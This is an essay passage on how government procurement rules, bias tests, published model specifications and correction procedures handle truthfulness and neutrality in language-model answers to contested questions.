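Under a narrow reading, OMB's rule against ideological dogmas and partisan judgments allows a model to name the best-supported answer. A scientific finding doesn't become a partisan judgment just because one party's voters are more likely to accept it. The memorandum's emphasis on scientific inquiry supports the same conclusion.

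The Energy Department's clause is harder to satisfy. Unless a user asks for a particular perspective, default responses may not "promote or disadvantage any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". The belief that humans aren't causing the warming is a viewpoint, and a plain "Yes" disadvantages it. Treating both positions equally would satisfy the clause, but it would be false balance and would break the contract's accuracy requirement. A sensible official would probably read "viewpoint" as political opinion, but the clause doesn't define the word.

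Tests for bias can create the same conflict. In a prompt-pair test, an evaluator gives a model two prompts that differ in political direction and compares the responses. Suppose one prompt asks for evidence that humans are warming the planet and the other asks for evidence that they aren't. An accurate model can give much stronger evidence in response to the first, so it will fail the test if the evaluator expects equally strong responses.

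A better test would pair claims on which the evidence is similarly lopsided. The evaluator could ask about two false claims, that humans have no effect on the climate and that nuclear power kills more people per unit of electricity than coal. The first appeals mostly to opponents of climate regulation and the second to opponents of nuclear power. A neutral model should correct both equally firmly. Someone would still have to judge that the evidence is equally lopsided, but the test wouldn't penalize a model just because one side happens to be wrong.

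Policy questions, such as whether the government should tax carbon, depend on values as well as facts, so a model can set out the main arguments without choosing. Many other questions are partly factual and partly political. "Will a carbon tax hurt the economy?" has a factual part about costs and a political part about which costs matter, and supporters and opponents of the tax may disagree about which part is which. Under a rule to "be truthful about facts and neutral about values", whoever grades the answer has to decide which parts of the question are factual.

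### Examples that are too easy

Worked examples could show how a developer wants its model to handle such questions. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have "overdetermined answers" and don't teach the model or the reader what to do in difficult cases. An answer is overdetermined when every relevant principle leads to it. "Is the Earth flat?" would have an overdetermined answer, because a model would say no whether it prioritized truth, neutrality or the user's interests.

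The explorer's birth year is a harder example because the principles conflict, even without any politics. The first version of the Spec, published in 2024, ranked five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Nearly everyone would agree with this order, but it doesn't settle whether a model that is 80% sure should say "1873" or "probably 1873". The table shows two sets of scores that both fit the ranking.

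| | Confident, right | Hedged, right | No answer | Hedged, wrong | Confident, wrong | Expected score of "1873" | Expected score of "probably 1873" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild penalties | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Heavy penalties | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | −1 | −3 | 0.20 | 0.44 |

Raising the penalties from mild to heavy changes the winner from the flat answer to the hedged one. A developer who publishes the ranking but not the penalties has not disclosed the part of the standard that decides between them.

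Mowshowitz's criticism is one reader's assessment, and he otherwise thinks highly of the document. Easy examples are also useful because they show that a model shouldn't treat every question as a dilemma. But users can't learn from them how a developer resolves conflicts between its own principles. When principles conflict, the model's behavior depends on how graders applied them during training, or on how the model generalizes from them.

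### Does publishing the standard help?

OpenAI defends publishing its Model Spec as a way to let outsiders check and improve its rules. *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls the document a public reference point that people can critique. In September 2025, OpenAI changed several parts of the Spec in response to public input, including "Seek the truth together", the section on objectivity and honesty.

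But a published rule is only useful if models follow it. In the October 2025 Spec, OpenAI acknowledged that its production models didn't yet fully reflect the document. It had reported earlier, in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, that adherence had improved significantly but still had considerable room to improve. Because the rules are public, outside researchers can now check adherence too, as *SpecEval* (2025) does for several developers' specifications.

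Publishing a standard also works better for rules than for character. Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. It is fairly easy to check whether a model left out an important perspective, but much harder to check whether it showed good judgment. Good judgment may still produce better answers to questions the rules don't cover.

### Letting users see the evidence

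A model has less power as an arbiter when it shows its evidence. If it answers "Probably 1873, because three independent records give it," a reader can check the records and reject the conclusion. OMB's suggestion that agencies look for products that cite their sources helps readers do this, but the Energy Department's clause unfortunately leaves it out.

Most readers won't check an answer, but a mistake can be found even if only a few do. Suppose one reader in 1,000 examines the sources closely enough to notice a mistake. After 5,000 people have read the answer, there is a 99.3% chance that at least one of them has noticed. A large readership therefore makes a mistake easier to find, though it also makes it more harmful. An answer that gives only the year, "1871", leaves readers much less to examine.

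The model still selects which evidence to show. If it has never encountered the three records, it will cite the encyclopedia, and the citation may make the wrong year look better supported than it is. Readers who already know the subject can catch this, but they rarely ask the question.

### Would several models be safer than one?

If people use several models with different standards, a mistake in one of them won't reach everybody. Suppose ten models have equal numbers of users, and each is wrong on 10% of contested questions. On average, a tenth of the answers are wrong whether the models share one standard or have ten independent ones, but models that share a standard make the same mistakes, so each mistake reaches every user.

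| | All ten models wrong | Models disagree |
|---|---|---|
| One shared standard | 10% of questions | Never |
| Ten independent standards | Practically never | About 65% of questions |
| Partly shared: 5% of questions mislead every model, and other mistakes are independent | About 5% of questions | About 40% of questions |

Independent standards let anyone who compares models spot mistakes, but they don't make the average answer more accurate. Real models are probably closest to the last row. They learn from much of the same text, so the seventy copies could mislead all of them, and developers often test them with the same answer keys. Agreement between models is weaker evidence for an answer the more similar the models are.

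Government purchasing could make language models more alike. Every company that wants to sell a language model to a US agency faces the same two principles, and an agency can apply the same test suite to all of the models. Shared minimum standards of accuracy do no harm if they rule out only clear falsehoods. But if a government test marked one answer to a disputed question as correct, every competing company would have a reason to train its model to give that answer.

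### Correcting mistakes

A standard doesn't have to be right at first if people can correct it. OMB requires vendors to provide a way to report bad outputs, and agencies to have procedures for their staff to do so. The Department of Energy goes further by requiring contractors to sort and address reports, give the department summaries on request and recheck compliance every year. If the government notifies a contractor of repeated or systemic inaccuracies, the contractor must take corrective measures within an agreed time.

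These procedures depend on who can use them and what counts as proof. The department's process serves users of government systems, so a local historian who finds the explorer's baptism record has no obvious way to use it. The contractor must accept reports of bias as well as error, so users can report a true answer they dislike through the same channel as a false one.

Counting the reports would repeat the mistake of counting documents. Ten thousand complaints copied from one campaign contain no more evidence than the first, while a single complaint with a photograph of a parish register might settle the matter. A good procedure would therefore ask for evidence, judge each report by it and publish the reasons for the decision. It should also let people reopen a question when new evidence appears, as Evans and colleagues' warning about precedent implies.

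Textbooks gave the wrong number of human chromosomes for three decades. A developer can change a model's answer for all its users much faster than publishers can replace textbooks. The developer can also spread a bad correction just as fast, so it should keep a public record of what it changed and why.
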